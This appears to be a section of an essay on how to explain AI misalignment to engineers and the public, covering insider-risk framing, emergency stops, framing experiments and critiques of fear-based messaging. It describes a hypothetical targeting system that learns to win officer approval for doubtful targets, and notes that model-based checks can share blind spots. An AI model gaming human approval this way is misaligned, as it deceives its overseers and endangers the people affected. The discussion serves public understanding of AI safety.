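Engineers can also draw the wrong lesson from a dramatic incident. They may blame a careless company, or feel reassured because somebody stopped the system in time. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personalised stories written with an AI's help could make distant policy risks feel close. It cites earlier research suggesting that accounts of single cases may not change attitudes to whole systems. Stories change attitudes best when they are connected to credible and typical causes, so an account of a break-in should explain what the system's training rewarded and how often similar behaviour occurs.

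Exaggeration is another danger. If researchers told a model to reach its goal "at all costs", a report that leaves out this instruction makes the behaviour look spontaneous. An engineer who later learns about the instruction will trust the next report less.

Real failures, along with an explanation of how training caused them, probably persuade engineers best. The failures give sceptics the evidence they ask for, and the explanation shows why the behaviour might happen again. This judgement rests on indirect evidence.

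### Using engineering terms

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described AI models in terms familiar to security engineers. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argues that companies should treat advanced models like insiders with access to important systems. A model needn't be malicious to pose a risk, since any capable insider can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies already limit what insiders can access and record what they do. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

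This approach starts from a fact engineers can check. They can't trace a modern model's behaviour to particular training data or weights the way they could trace older software's behaviour to particular code. The remedies are also familiar to engineers. Some developers in Lee and colleagues' study already limited their agents' tools or required a person to approve risky actions. But the study's interviews show only that developers think in these terms. Nobody has tested whether describing misalignment this way makes them take it more seriously.

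Nadella's proposals might instead make readers less concerned about misalignment. He introduces them with the words "Setting aside the hard problem of alignment", so a reader could adopt all of them and leave misalignment to somebody else. The word "compromised" also suggests an attacker, which turns the reader's attention back to misuse.

"Reliability" can also mislead because it suggests random faults. Suppose a checking program misses one error in 100. Two independent checks would together miss one in 10,000. But if both checks use models that learned the same shortcut in training, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second check adds almost nothing. Fourteen of the 35 IBM developers validated their agents' actions, in some cases by using one model to check another. Engineers know about failures with a common cause, so starting with those failures may be a better way to introduce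 misalignment than talking about reliability in general.

### Starting from military use

Many technical people already object to weapons that kill without a human decision. Someone discussing misalignment with them could start from that objection and ask what could go wrong even if an officer had to approve every strike.

A targeting system might be trained with a reward each time an officer approves its recommendation. Its designers want it to find legitimate targets, but it could also earn rewards by presenting doubtful targets persuasively. If it learned to do that, an officer would still approve every strike, but the system would have learned to win approval instead of finding the right targets. People can understand misalignment from this example without having to imagine a superintelligence.

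There is little evidence for this approach. AI Impacts found that arguments about human processes and dangerous tools persuaded the public more than arguments about new agents, but its test was small and informal. No experiment has presented people with military AI first and then measured their concern about misalignment.

Starting a discussion of misalignment with military AI could easily strengthen the belief that the real problem is who controls the weapon. It could also tie misalignment to one side of a political argument, so that engineers who support the armed forces dismiss it as part of an anti-war campaign. Others may want their country to have military AI because they think it is powerful and dangerous. People who came to discuss a war might feel tricked if the speaker turned to misalignment.

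### Do existential warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

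The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines expected such harms to have somewhat less impact, but this didn't replicate in the larger third experiment.

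Participants also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to measuring how people rank misuse against misalignment, although immediate harms also include bias and job losses. The result suggests that warnings can make people more worried about an AI catastrophe without changing which harms they rank first.

The experiments can't show whether extinction warnings distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such warnings might affect funding or regulators' attention even if individuals still worry about present harms.

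### Should communicators listen instead?

O'Donovan and colleagues would question the aim of changing people's minds. They argue that scientists and policymakers have often wrongly blamed public mistrust of technology on ignorance. They want AI researchers and policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones, and they call for more dialogue between researchers and the public. On this view, someone who ranks misuse first may have good reasons, and anyone campaigning to correct the ranking would be mistaking a disagreement about values for a lack of knowledge.

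Part of this objection is hard to dispute. Rethink Priorities' results show that a communicator who doesn't listen will often answer the wrong objection. Gates's interviews, which had the longest-lasting reported effects, consisted largely of asking researchers what they thought.

Listening to technical people can't settle whether a future AI system will pursue a harmful goal. That depends on how training works and how well people can control the result, and a whole profession could be wrong about it. If engineers believe that software can only do what somebody programmed it to do, telling them about contrary evidence need not disrespect their priorities. They may accept the evidence and still decide that fraud or military AI deserves their attention first.

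### Informing people or frightening them

A campaign can raise concern about AI without teaching people anything about misalignment. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. That may be good advice for a campaign that wants AI regulation, but worrying about job losses doesn't teach an engineer how an AI system might acquire the wrong goal.

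A 2023 editorial in *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial and argues that a possible disaster deserves a serious look on less evidence if it would be enormous. People can discuss such a disaster without trying to frighten anyone, but they have to explain how it could happen and how uncertain it is.

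People who rate the risk higher aren't necessarily better informed. At Harvard, attendees became more confident as well as more worried, and the newcomers' confidence rose the most. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. But an hour spent mainly on one speaker's case can also make people more confident, and AI Impacts' participants moved the other way when they saw counterarguments.

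A better test would check what people understood. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health chatbots, some participants read about how the technology works and then about the risks that follow from it. The researchers measured general trust in the chatbots separately from people's confidence in deciding when to rely on them. A similar study of misalignment could ask engineers to explain why an agent went wrong and to say what evidence would make them less worried.

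Informing people also means telling them facts that make the danger look smaller. An engineer who hears about the attack on Hugging Face should also hear that ordinary safeguards made such behaviour much rarer in OpenAI's later tests.
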